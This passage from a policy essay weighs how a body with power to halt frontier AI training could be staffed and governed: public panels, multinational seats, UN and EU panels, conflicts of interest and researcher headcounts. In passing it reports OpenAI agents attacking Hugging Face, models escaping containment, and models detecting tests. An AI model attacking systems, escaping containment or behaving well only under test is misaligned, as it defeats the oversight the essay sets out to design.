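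The body could draw a pool of perhaps fifty members of the public each year, train them and clear them to see confidential material, then call twelve of them for each case. A halted run could resume only if the twelve and the expert members, voting separately, both agreed. This would give the public a veto over resuming, but it would also make halts last longer, because either group could refuse.

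Even a perfect lottery limited to United States residents would leave out about 96 per cent of the people a global catastrophe would threaten.

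## The case for members from several countries

Fairness to those people is one reason to give other countries seats. A more practical reason is that a body can order a halt to training only at companies under its authority. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without making the rest of the world join them, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

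Six months is long enough for many halts. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and a national body could order something similar without giving up much of the country's lead. The case for foreign members is stronger for longer halts and for halts that drive work abroad. An American order could still apply to an American company's work overseas, but not to engineers who resign and join a foreign company.

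Still, several countries can halt frontier AI development together without setting up a joint body. Under the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side checked the other's compliance itself. Washington and Beijing could each set up a national body with the power to halt development and agree to coordinate their halts.

The argument for including members from several countries depends on trust. Arms inspectors can count missiles, but a decision to halt AI development may be based on an ambiguous test result. If a body of seven Americans told China to stop a training run in Hangzhou because they found the safety case weak, the Chinese government would suspect them of protecting America's lead. The US government would suspect seven Chinese professors of the same bias toward their own country. Each government is more likely to comply if someone it trusts has read the evidence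 and voted for the halt.

Governments can also get compliance by controlling supplies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries with certified rules for frontier AI should be able to import the most advanced chips. Most countries would take the threat seriously, because many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies worldwide. Of the two countries whose consent matters most, China would be less affected because it makes some of its own chips, and the United States would hardly be affected because its companies design most of the best ones.

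### Vetoes, delay and leaks

A government that lets outsiders stop its most valuable industry will want a veto over their decisions. Suppose ten countries each have a veto and a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a justified halt. If they decide independently, the halt goes ahead only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), compared with 81 per cent for two countries. Real governments don't decide independently. Allies tend to vote together, which makes agreement more likely, but rivals may oppose each other's proposals out of habit.

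Governments can also be slow. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, they review drafts and approve summaries, and an assessment takes six to seven years, as Tony Oweke explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The comparison is a little unfair, because scientific review takes much of that time, and a halting body would read one safety case rather than the literature of a whole field.

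Leaks are the hardest of these problems to fix afterwards. Members need to see the evidence before they vote, and that evidence may be dangerous. If a test shows that a model can break into banks, the test record may explain how. Members might also learn how a company trains its models, and if that leaked, a halt meant to slow a race could help whoever is behind. Scher and colleagues want a treaty but count leaks through inspections among its risks.

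Each extra country with a vote adds to these drawbacks. The benefit comes mostly from including the few countries that could train a frontier model, which is a reason to prefer a small group to a body like the UN General Assembly.

### The UN and EU panels

Two official AI panels already have members from many countries. Neither can order a halt.

| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 60, the maximum |
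| Candidates | Open call; governments may also nominate | Open call |
| Who appoints them | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission |
| Term | Three years | Two years, renewable |
| Nationality | At most two per country | One to three per European country, with exceptions; at least four fifths European |
| Expertise | AI and related fields, with a mix of disciplines | At least one of eight listed fields |
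| Powers | Publishes reports | Gives advice, asks for information, issues alerts |

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to non-military AI. It also requires the panel's annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which leaves the panel little room to tell governments to stop anything. No more than two members may share an employer or other affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

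People from hostile countries can evidently serve on the same panel, at least when it has no power over those countries. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted to appoint António Guterres's 40 choices for the UN's Scientific Panel on AI. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The 40 include people from Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

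Even so, countries argued about how close the panel should be to governments. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how it was run and a bigger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns that a panel too close to governments loses scientific credibility, and that governments may ignore one that is cut off from them. Countries agreed much more widely on keeping technology companies at a distance, although four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for American ones.

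The EU panel has more influence over companies. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, and for expertise in at least one of these fields:

- evaluating what models can do
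- assessing risk
- technical safeguards
- misuse and other risks from deployed models
- offensive cyber capabilities
- developers' own security
- risks that emerge from a model's behaviour, such as deception
- measuring the computing power used in training

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. Once the office has all the information it wants, it has two weeks to decide whether to act, and it can close the alert. The Commission holds the power to restrict or recall a model.

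The panel held a special meeting on loss of control in October 2026, about three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to say, among other things, when their models had escaped containment and whether the EU was affected. This was useful work for a panel whose members had taken up their posts only in June, but it came too late to stop the attack.

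### Did national quotas cost the EU panel expertise?

The quotas cover the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Kai Zenner (2025) complained that member states had pressed the Commission to adopt them. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could supply someone ready to deal with frontier AI. He wanted people who had worked as external testers of frontier models, including some in their 20s and 30s. The rules let the Commission skip a country if it has no qualified applicant or if including it would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. Zenner urged the Commission to do so.

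The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) defended a minimum of one expert per country, partly to stop a few countries from dominating. The institute pointed out that this left about half the seats open to anyone qualified, including some people from outside Europe.

Both wrote before the Commission had chosen anyone. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* now lists every member's nationality. Every quota country except Liechtenstein has a member. Sixteen have exactly one, so the minimum probably decided at most 16 seats, and some of those members would surely have been chosen without it. The upper limits may have mattered as much. Seven countries, including France and Germany, have three members, the most allowed. Eleven members come from outside the quota countries, one below the limit. Two of them are American and one is Chinese.

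The panel includes the kind of people Zenner wanted. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. Only a comparison of the members with the applicants the Commission rejected would show whether the quotas kept out anyone better.

A weak member does little harm on this panel, because the Commission usually gives each task to three people and can pick the best three. A halting body of nine could not leave weak members out of its decisions in this way. Each member would have 11 per cent of the vote, and a quota for even five countries would fill most of the seats.

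### Who would sit on a body that could stop training

The proposals for international bodies with the power to halt AI development describe what to stop in much more detail than who would decide. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a single international institution do all the world's most advanced AI research. Member countries would ban everyone else from training runs above a computing limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation.

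The United States and China might lead MAGIC at first, with a promise that every other country could join. Its designers expect open membership to conflict with security, so they suggest that many countries join the ban but few people get access to the research. They would choose researchers for their expertise, after checks on security and conflicts of interest, with as much international representation as possible. They don't describe a governing council, seats or a voting rule.

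In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) add a "kill switch" to MAGIC, with regular drills to measure how long it takes to halt a training run. They expect "world leaders" to use it in some passages and national or international regulators in others, a difference that would matter a great deal in an emergency.

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offer a far more specific proposal, a draft treaty that bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Some leading models used more than that in 2025, so the treaty itself would halt frontier training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. A technical body could pause an approved run that began to look dangerous. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee that body and act only by consensus. Either government could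 veto the technical body's decisions.

This arrangement makes it hard to start a training run but easy to keep one going. Before training begins, either country can stop the run by refusing approval. Once training is under way, the technical body decides whether to pause it, and the government whose developer is training the model could veto that decision. Removing each government's veto over pauses on its own territory would fix this, but it would also remove a reason for both to sign.

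Scher and colleagues deliberately don't specify which other countries would join the council, and expect countries to negotiate its membership. Until then, the council could invite other countries to its debates but not give them a vote. France or India, for example, would have to obey rules that two other governments could change without them.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists the project's members as the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands and Japan. The first five already share intelligence, so they would worry less about leaks. But a group without China would have to rely on pressure rather than consent to stop AI training there.

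The AI companies' calls in 2026 were vaguer than any of these. The employees' July letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, and Amodei's September essay both call for international efforts, but neither describes a body with members.

### A board like the atomic energy agency's

In 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, and its Board of Governors has 35 member countries.

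The agency's statute reserves some seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten most advanced members, then adds the most advanced country from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. This usually produces 13 countries, and for decades the United States and China have both been among them. All the agency's members elect the other 22 for two-year terms, with a set share for each region.

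An AI board built this way would in practice guarantee seats to the United States and China, but each would have only one vote in 35. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes two thirds as the IAEA's majority for important matters. The IAEA's statute requires a two-thirds majority for the budget, but a simple majority decides most other questions, including whether a country has broken its nuclear obligations. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and with China and Russia among the three against.

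If all 35 members of an AI board voted, 18 could order a halt by simple majority. A two-thirds rule would raise that to 24, so the United States or China would need 11 other countries to vote with it to block a halt. Each might find that many among its allies and trading partners, but could not be sure of their votes.

The United States and China tolerate the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency because it has little power over them. The agency can report a country to the UN Security Council, but both have a veto there. They are also among the five countries that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, so they choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI board would need authority over the world's most advanced programmes, the kind that the nuclear system mostly leaves alone.

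The formula for seats would also be hard to update. In 1999 the agency's members approved expanding its board to 43 seats, but 25 years later too few countries had ratified the change for it to take effect. The list of countries able to train frontier AI could change several times in that period.

### Delegates and individuals

IAEA governors represent their countries. Their governments instruct them and can replace them at any time. Members of the UN and EU panels instead serve in a personal capacity. The EU's experts may neither seek nor take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

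A government's delegate can promise that the government will comply with a halt, which a member serving as an individual can't. But the delegate may have orders to vote against a halt however bad the evidence looks. Individuals can follow the evidence more freely, though a professor at a state university in Beijing and an American whose laboratory depends on federal grants may both worry about the consequences of voting to halt a model from their own country.

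Morse and colleagues wanted the UN panel to have a committee of 15 to 20 independent experts to draft the annual report and a council of 40 countries to approve it. Any country could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would require a two-thirds vote of the council. The General Assembly chose a single panel of individuals instead.

Their division of labour might work better for a halting body than for a report. A panel of individuals could order a halt, which would stand unless governments overturned it within a few weeks. If the US and Chinese governments both had to agree to overturn it, neither could protect its own developers by acting alone.

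The World Trade Organization has a similar rule. A ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This worked for two decades, but the United States objected to the organisation's appeals judges and blocked new appointments. By December 2019, too few judges were left to hear appeals. A government that can't veto a body's decisions may still be able to stop its work by blocking appointments.

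### Visas, clearances and company secrets

Members have to be able to get to the meeting. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 the United States refused a visa to his successor, Mahmoud Abbas, who spoke by video. If a halting body met in San Francisco, American officials could affect a close vote by taking a month to issue a member's visa.

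The MAGIC proposal suggests putting the consortium's facility somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. That would make meetings easier, but members may still need to inspect a data centre in Texas. A treaty could require each country to let the body's members in within a day or two, and count a refusal as a vote for the halt.

Security clearance is a bigger obstacle. The United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens. The export-control order of June 2026 would also have kept a French or Chinese member of a halting body from examining the two Anthropic models it covered, unless the member had an exemption. Any law or treaty that gives foreign members a vote must also give them access to the relevant models and classified information.

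Companies will resist showing trade secrets to people from rival countries. The EU deals with this by letting very few people see them. If three members of its panel are working on a case and need a company's documents, a third of the whole panel must first approve the request. If the AI Office then decides the request is justified, only those three see the documents, for a limited time. The Commission's powers to demand information, and access to models where necessary, were due to become binding in August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

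Letting only three members read the documents behind an alert protects secrets well, but the other 57 might have to vote without seeing them. On a halting body, Beijing would then have to trust whichever three people had read the documents, which is the problem that foreign members were supposed to solve.

The draft treaty allows wider access under closer supervision. Inspectors could examine a developer's code and data at the training site, with a log of everything they opened. They couldn't take any storage devices away, but they could still remember a clever idea. A halting body could reduce that risk by showing all its members what a model did in tests and letting only a few see how the company trained it. This would be enough when the model's behaviour makes the danger plain, but less useful when the company's main evidence of safety is how it trained the model.

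## Whether financial ties change votes, and which rules deal with them

A government will accept a halt more readily if the few people who read the secret evidence have no financial stake in the result. But strict rules on financial ties shrink the pool of qualified people, so it matters how much those ties change votes. Nobody has studied this on a body that can halt AI development, but several researchers have studied it at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve new drugs.

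### What the drug committees' votes show

At a 2005 committee meeting on the risks of three painkillers, people who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for people without such ties. Without the paid consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market (Lurie and colleagues, 2006, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*).

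Newspapers reported that vote because it looked so bad, so it may not be typical. Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. They worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, but they found a weaker link between ties and votes than the painkiller vote would suggest. At 76 of the meetings, they could analyse a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. Members with a tie to any affected company were about 10 per cent more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one. Excluding members with ties would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but it would not have changed the outcome at any of these meetings.

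Oddly, the effect came from ties to the drug's competitors, which made members 20 per cent more likely to vote for the drug. Members with ties to the drug's maker were estimated to be less likely to vote for it, but that estimate was based on 11 meetings and was compatible with anything from a large bias against the maker to a large bias in its favour. The FDA may already have excluded the people closest to the maker, or people who consult for drug companies may tend to think well of drugs in general.

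*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting for a drug were 1.49 times as high among members with ties only to its maker as among members without ties. If a member without ties was equally likely to vote either way, such a tie would raise the chance of a favourable vote from 50 to 60 per cent. Among members who sat on an advisory board for the maker and for no other affected company, the odds were 4.97 times as high, which would raise that chance to 83 per cent. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no clear bias.

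None of this proves that money caused the votes, because companies may choose doctors who already like their products as advisers. Those doctors may still favor the company even if a rule makes them give up their fees.

Other researchers think concern about financial ties has done more harm than the ties themselves. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found only a weak link between ties and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Cooper and Golec also report that the average expertise of the committees fell sharply and votes for approval rose after an act of Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as better drugs coming up for review. But the rule,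 which was meant to make committees tougher on companies, may have made them more lenient by removing the members best able to find fault.

The same two researchers had earlier found that recommendations from committees that included members with financial ties more often matched the FDA's final decisions, according to Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015). Agreement with the FDA is a poor test of a committee's judgement. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that when the FDA disagreed with its advisers between 2010 and 2021, it was usually more favourable to the drug than they were. A committee biased towards approval would therefore also match the FDA more often.

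Appointing lay members does not remove industry money either. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked up which advocacy groups these people were active in and who funded the groups. At 38 per cent of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11 per cent of the meetings, the money came from the maker of the drug under review. They did not test whether these ties changed votes.

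### Why a halting body could be different

The drug committees are probably a mild test of whether financial ties change votes. The FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, so the studies provide little evidence about people with millions of dollars in shares, such as some former AI staff. *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (Golec and Vernon, 2009) also found that the committees' meetings had little or no effect on the companies' share prices. An order to stop training a company's next model could easily move its share price. If the price fell 10 per cent, a member with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 by voting for the halt.

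Drug committees also judge clinical trials, which measure benefits and harms in patients. A halting body may have to judge whether a model behaved well because it is safe or because it detected that it was being tested. When the evidence is ambiguous, a member can more easily reach a conclusion that suits their financial interests without noticing the bias. FDA committees only advise, though, and members might take more care if their votes were binding.

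Pham-Kanter's finding about members with ties to both sides applies only partly here. Someone who consults for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has no obvious reason to favour one of them, and might judge a case about one company fairly. But a halt to all frontier training would cost all three clients money, so all three ties would give the consultant reason to oppose it.

### The ties people in AI have

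Shares are the easiest tie to see and value. Consulting may matter more than the fees suggest, if Pham-Kanter's result for advisory boards applies here. A member's spouse may work for a developer and be paid largely in shares. Many members could also expect a good job at a developer later. *Conflicted scientists* (McComas, Tuite and Sherman, 2005) calls this general difficulty the "shared pool" dilemma, in which regulators and companies want advice from the same people.

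Professors are less detached from the industry than they seem. When Representative Ro Khanna held a roundtable of academics to bring "some objectivity" to AI policy, more than two thirds of them had ties to large technology companies that he hadn't disclosed, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. Before the European Commission appointed its AI panel, ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) warned it about company money in universities. The EU's AI Act requires the panel's members to show that they are independent of every AI provider.

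Grants can tie a member to AI companies indirectly. A philanthropist may own shares in AI companies and also pay for AI safety research or government staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022) describes how a philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, indirectly paid the salaries of people working in the White House science office while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. A member who depends on such a funder may know which decisions would please the funder, even if the member owns no shares.

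In September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times reported that a similar chain linked the UN's scientific panel on AI to OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it was assessing, through the panel's close ties to donors who had financed them. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). A shared donor is a looser tie than a shareholding, and it doesn't show that anyone changed a conclusion. How much it matters depends on whether the donor could withdraw the money and how badly the panel or its members need it.

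Two months earlier, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions and no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. Published declarations would have let readers check the newspaper's claims. The problem dates partly from the panel's founding, when governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and so adopted a vague resolution that left its rules of procedure open, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains.

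### Disclosure and recusal

Members who disclose their ties lose some privacy but little else, and disclosure lets everyone discount a vote that looks self-interested. But people tend to disclose only what the form asks for. In 2002 the FDA told committee members to state whether a tie was to a drug's maker or to a competitor, without requiring them to name the competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that members named the competitor in 54 per cent of cases before the change and 1 per cent afterwards. Kanter and Mankowitz note that the current form covers ties to advocacy groups under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2 per cent of the form. An AI body's form would need separate questions about grants, the grant-makers' own investments, relatives' employers and talks about future jobs.

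Recusal means that a member with a conflict of interest withdraws from the decision. US law already requires it of federal officials when a decision would affect their own finances, those of a spouse or young child, or those of a company with which they are discussing a job. The law does not cover close friends. Recusal also deprives the body of the member's expertise, as happened when Christiano withdrew from the US government's model evaluations.

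The FDA has often avoided that drawback by granting waivers. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, it could let an expert take part if the financial interest was too small to affect their integrity and the agency's need for them outweighed the conflict. An agency that badly wants a particular specialist will usually judge its need to be great, so someone outside a halting body should decide on its waivers and publish them. The FDA has never published the waivers it grants for ties that only look bad, although it issues them at 27 per cent of meetings.

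A middle course is to let people with ties explain the evidence but not vote. Morse and colleagues suggested something similar for the UN panel. Its main committee would have had no members with direct ties to industry or government, but each working group could have included up to three specialists with industry ties. This keeps some of the expertise, though a persuasive specialist can still influence how others vote.

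In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the company they audit but would only require others to disclose theirs. That is reasonable for a large audit team, where a senior person checks the others' work. A halting body has reason to be stricter, because every voting member is in effect a lead auditor.

### Selling shares, and what Anthropic's listing changed

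Divestiture, the sale of whatever creates the conflict, lets a member take part in every case. The member gives up any later rise in the price and usually owes tax at once. In the United States, someone who sells $10 million of shares that cost almost nothing could owe about $2.4 million in federal tax.

Federal officials can postpone that tax bill under section 1043 of the tax code. An official who must sell an asset because of a conflict of interest first gets a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics. If the official then puts the proceeds into US government bonds or a diversified fund within 60 days, they owe the tax only when they sell those investments. The relief also covers spouses and young children. But it excludes "special government employees", who serve for no more than 130 days a year, and a part-time member of a halting body would probably be one. Members of a company's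 own committee wouldn't qualify either, unless they also held a qualifying government job. Congress could extend the relief cheaply, since it mostly delays the tax.

A blind trust is meant to be less demanding than making a member sell conflicting investments, but it is a poor substitute. A trustee takes over the member's investments and trades them without telling the member what the trust holds. A member who puts in $5 million of Anthropic shares still knows that the trust holds them at first, so US rules treat the original assets as a conflict until the trustee has sold them or they are nearly worthless. The trust is useful after the sale, because it keeps the member from knowing which new investments could create a conflict.

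Anthropic's listing on the stock market on 19 November 2026 made its shares easier to sell, because they now have a public price and a steady supply of buyers. However, companies commonly forbid staff and early investors to sell for up to six months after a listing, so a former employee appointed in December 2026 might have to recuse themselves until well into 2027. People with shares in unlisted companies often still need the company's permission to sell, or have to wait for a sale that it arranges.

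Tax relief does not make up for the gains people can miss when they have to sell. The shares fell below their offer price of $83 within a week, but by 4 December they stood about 45 per cent above it, as Fortune reported. Someone who had to sell $1 million of shares at the low point would have missed out on more than $450,000 in under a month. The candidates with the most useful recent experience are likely to have the most to lose from having to sell.

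Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press, so ordinary pension and index funds are likely to own some of it. A rule against any holding would therefore exclude almost everyone with a pension. US rules already ignore most holdings through diversified funds, which seems right here too. The listing also means that a member or junior analyst who knows about a coming halt could make a lot of money by betting that Anthropic's shares will fall. To prevent this, the body would need to ban its members, staff and their households from trading in AI companies at all.

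### Jobs before and after, and who pays

A cooling-off period is a fixed time that must pass between working for a company and overseeing it, or the reverse. Brundage and colleagues want such periods for auditors in both directions. A wait before someone joins gives loyalties time to fade, but the person's knowledge of the company's latest methods fades too. A short wait of perhaps a year, combined with recusal from cases about the former employer, would preserve more of that knowledge than a long one.

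US law mostly restricts whom former officials may lobby, not whom they may work for, so a ban on joining a developer after leaving the body would be stricter than usual. If a researcher could earn $400,000 a year at a developer and $200,000 elsewhere, a two-year ban would cost that person $400,000. The body could pay the difference. For nine such members, this would come to $3.6 million each time the full membership was replaced, which is trivial compared with the harm from stopping a frontier training run by mistake or failing to stop a dangerous one.

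Members and staff also need salaries that no single company can cut off. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund for outside assessments. It cites Enron as a warning, as Karpf does. For the UN panel, Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled contributions so that no single government's money can be linked to particular findings.

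Pooling works less well when there are only a few contributors. If one developer provided 40 per cent of the money, its threat to leave would put almost as much pressure on the body as if it paid for everything. All the companies would also have an interest in keeping the body small and underfunded. A compulsory levy, set by law for several years at a time, would deal with both problems, though it would give politicians control of the budget.

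### Nine members, five votes

A simple calculation shows how much these rules could matter. Suppose a body has nine members and needs five votes to halt a project. Each member has a 70 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous project as dangerous, and a 30 per cent chance of mistaking a safe project for a dangerous one. Members judge independently and vote accordingly, unless the table gives them a fixed vote.

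| Members and votes needed | Chance of halting a dangerous project | Chance of halting a safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Nine impartial members, five votes | 90% | 10% |
| Two of the nine always oppose a halt, five votes | 65% | 3% |
| Those two withdraw, four votes of seven | 87% | 13% |
| Those two withdraw, still five votes | 65% | 3% |
| Two of the nine always favour a halt, five votes | 97% | 35% |
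| Nine impartial members, four votes | 97% | 27% |

Recusal achieves nothing here if the body still needs five votes to order a halt, because an absent member has the same effect as one who always votes no. A company could exploit this by offering grants or consulting work to the institutes of members it expected to vote against it, so that those members had to withdraw. The body could lower the required number of votes when members withdraw or, better, call in two impartial substitutes, which would bring the figure back to 90 per cent. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan requires a supermajority to continue, so if the number of votes were fixed, each absence would help to keep the project stopped.

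Requiring only four votes of nine would halt more dangerous projects, but also more safe ones. The trade-off depends on how common dangerous projects are. If 5 projects in 100 are dangerous, the lower threshold would halt about 44 more safe projects for every additional dangerous one. That could still be worth it if the dangerous project would have killed millions of people and most halts of safe projects lasted a week.

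Two members who always oppose a halt are also far more biased than the average member with a tie in the FDA studies. If a tie shifted the odds by as much as Pham-Kanter found for members with ties only to the maker, a member's chance of recognising danger and voting to halt would fall from 70 to 61 per cent. With two such members, the body would halt 88 per cent of dangerous projects instead of 90. With two as biased as the advisory-board members, it would halt 78 per cent. The milder bias would do more damage if all nine members had it, reducing the figure to 75 per cent.

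The assumption that members judge independently is the most doubtful one. People who trained in the same laboratories or worked for the same company tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose that one danger in five is of a kind their shared training did not cover, and that each member recognises 30 per cent of those and 80 per cent of the rest. Each member is still right about 70 per cent of dangers overall, but the body now halts 80 per cent of dangerous projects instead of 90, even though nobody has a financial tie. If all nine members always agreed, it would halt only 70 per cent, the same as a single member would. Rules on financial ties can't fix this, and they could make it worse if the only people who pass them come from the same few universities.

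### Ties that favour a halt

Members can also gain from stopping a project. Someone with shares in Google may benefit when OpenAI has to stop work. An employee of a group that campaigns for a pause could lose their job by voting to let a dangerous-looking project continue. With two members who always favour a halt, the body would halt 35 per cent of safe projects instead of 10 per cent, as the table shows.

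On the drug committees, members with ties to a company's competitors were more likely to vote for its drug, which gives little support to the fear that they would vote against it. But the incentive could be stronger in AI, where a few months' delay in a close race could be worth a great deal to the runner-up. Drugs often have several competitors, and a committee's vote barely moves share prices. It therefore makes sense to apply the same rules on shares and consulting to ties with rivals as to ties with the company under review.

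*Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, an earlier version of Cooper and Golec's paper, found that members' ties to advocacy groups predicted their votes for or against approval better than their financial ties did. The UN's *Panel Members* lists Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer kinds of AI. A halt to the work of LawZero's commercial rivals might bring the nonprofit attention and donations. That is a weaker interest than owning shares, but if Bengio sat on a body that could halt AI development, he should have to declare it, just as someone from a company laboratory would have to declare their interests.

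Members' opinions are harder to deal with than their jobs. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a report on the FDA's committees, calls it "intellectual bias" when a member is so convinced of a view that they may not judge the evidence fairly. A body can't exclude everyone with a view about AI risk, because people who know the subject have usually formed one. It could instead ask candidates what evidence would change their minds. Someone who can't name any should not have a vote, whether they believe that every frontier model is safe or that none could be.

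### What would show how strict to be

The best rule depends on whether an expert with a tie is better than the untied person who would replace them. In the nine-member example, an ordinary tie lowers a member's chance of voting to halt a dangerous project from 70 to 61 per cent. If missed dangers are the only concern, replacing that member helps only if the newcomer's chance is above 61 per cent. A tie as strong as a seat on one company's advisory board lowers the chance to 32 per cent, and almost any competent outsider would do better. So if the FDA figures also hold for AI, a body should refuse a vote to anyone who advises a single developer, but banning all minor ties could do more harm than good. The effect of large shareholdings on votes hasn't been tested, but the sums involved are reason enough to require members to sell them.

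A halting body would cast too few votes to measure these effects itself. Nine members deciding ten cases a year would need about 175 years to cast as many votes as Pham-Kanter analysed. An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could write realistic safety cases, hide a serious flaw in some of them, label each with a randomly chosen developer's name, and give them to several hundred specialists with and without company ties. If people with OpenAI shares found fewer flaws when a case carried OpenAI's name than when it carried Google's, the difference would measure their bias. If those shareholders still found more flaws than specialists without ties, excluding them would make the body worse at spotting danger.

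## How many qualified people work outside the leading companies

Strict rules on financial ties do little harm if many people without ties could do the job equally well. But if almost everyone qualified works for a frontier developer, a halting body has to choose between members with ties and members who can't understand the evidence.

Members mainly need to be able to find the flaws in a safety case, and many people who can do that, or could learn to, work for governments, nonprofits and universities. If members had to have trained a frontier model in the past year, every candidate would work for a frontier developer or have only just left one, because only those companies train such models.

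### Counting safety researchers

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (September 2025), the fullest recent headcount, estimates that the field has the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its author used an AI search tool to find organisations, then went through their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety.

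The technical list has 620 active researchers. Of these, 90 worked for big AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The other 530, or 85 per cent, worked elsewhere.

The company figures are almost certainly too low, or use a very narrow definition of safety research, since about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI alone. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, by the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), roughly estimates that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests three or four hundred. If the companies employ 350 people on safety, the share working elsewhere drops to 60 per cent, still a majority.

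The count of outsiders misses some people and overcounts others. One academic commented that it leaves out many university researchers who work on safety without calling it that, and suggested looking at Chinese institutes too. A researcher at a Cambridge centre, which is listed as having 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice.

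The figures below for the bodies that a government would try to recruit from are the September 2025 estimates, except the one for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. That figure is from 2026 and comes from AISI's website.

| Organisation | People working on AI safety | Year |
|---|---|---|
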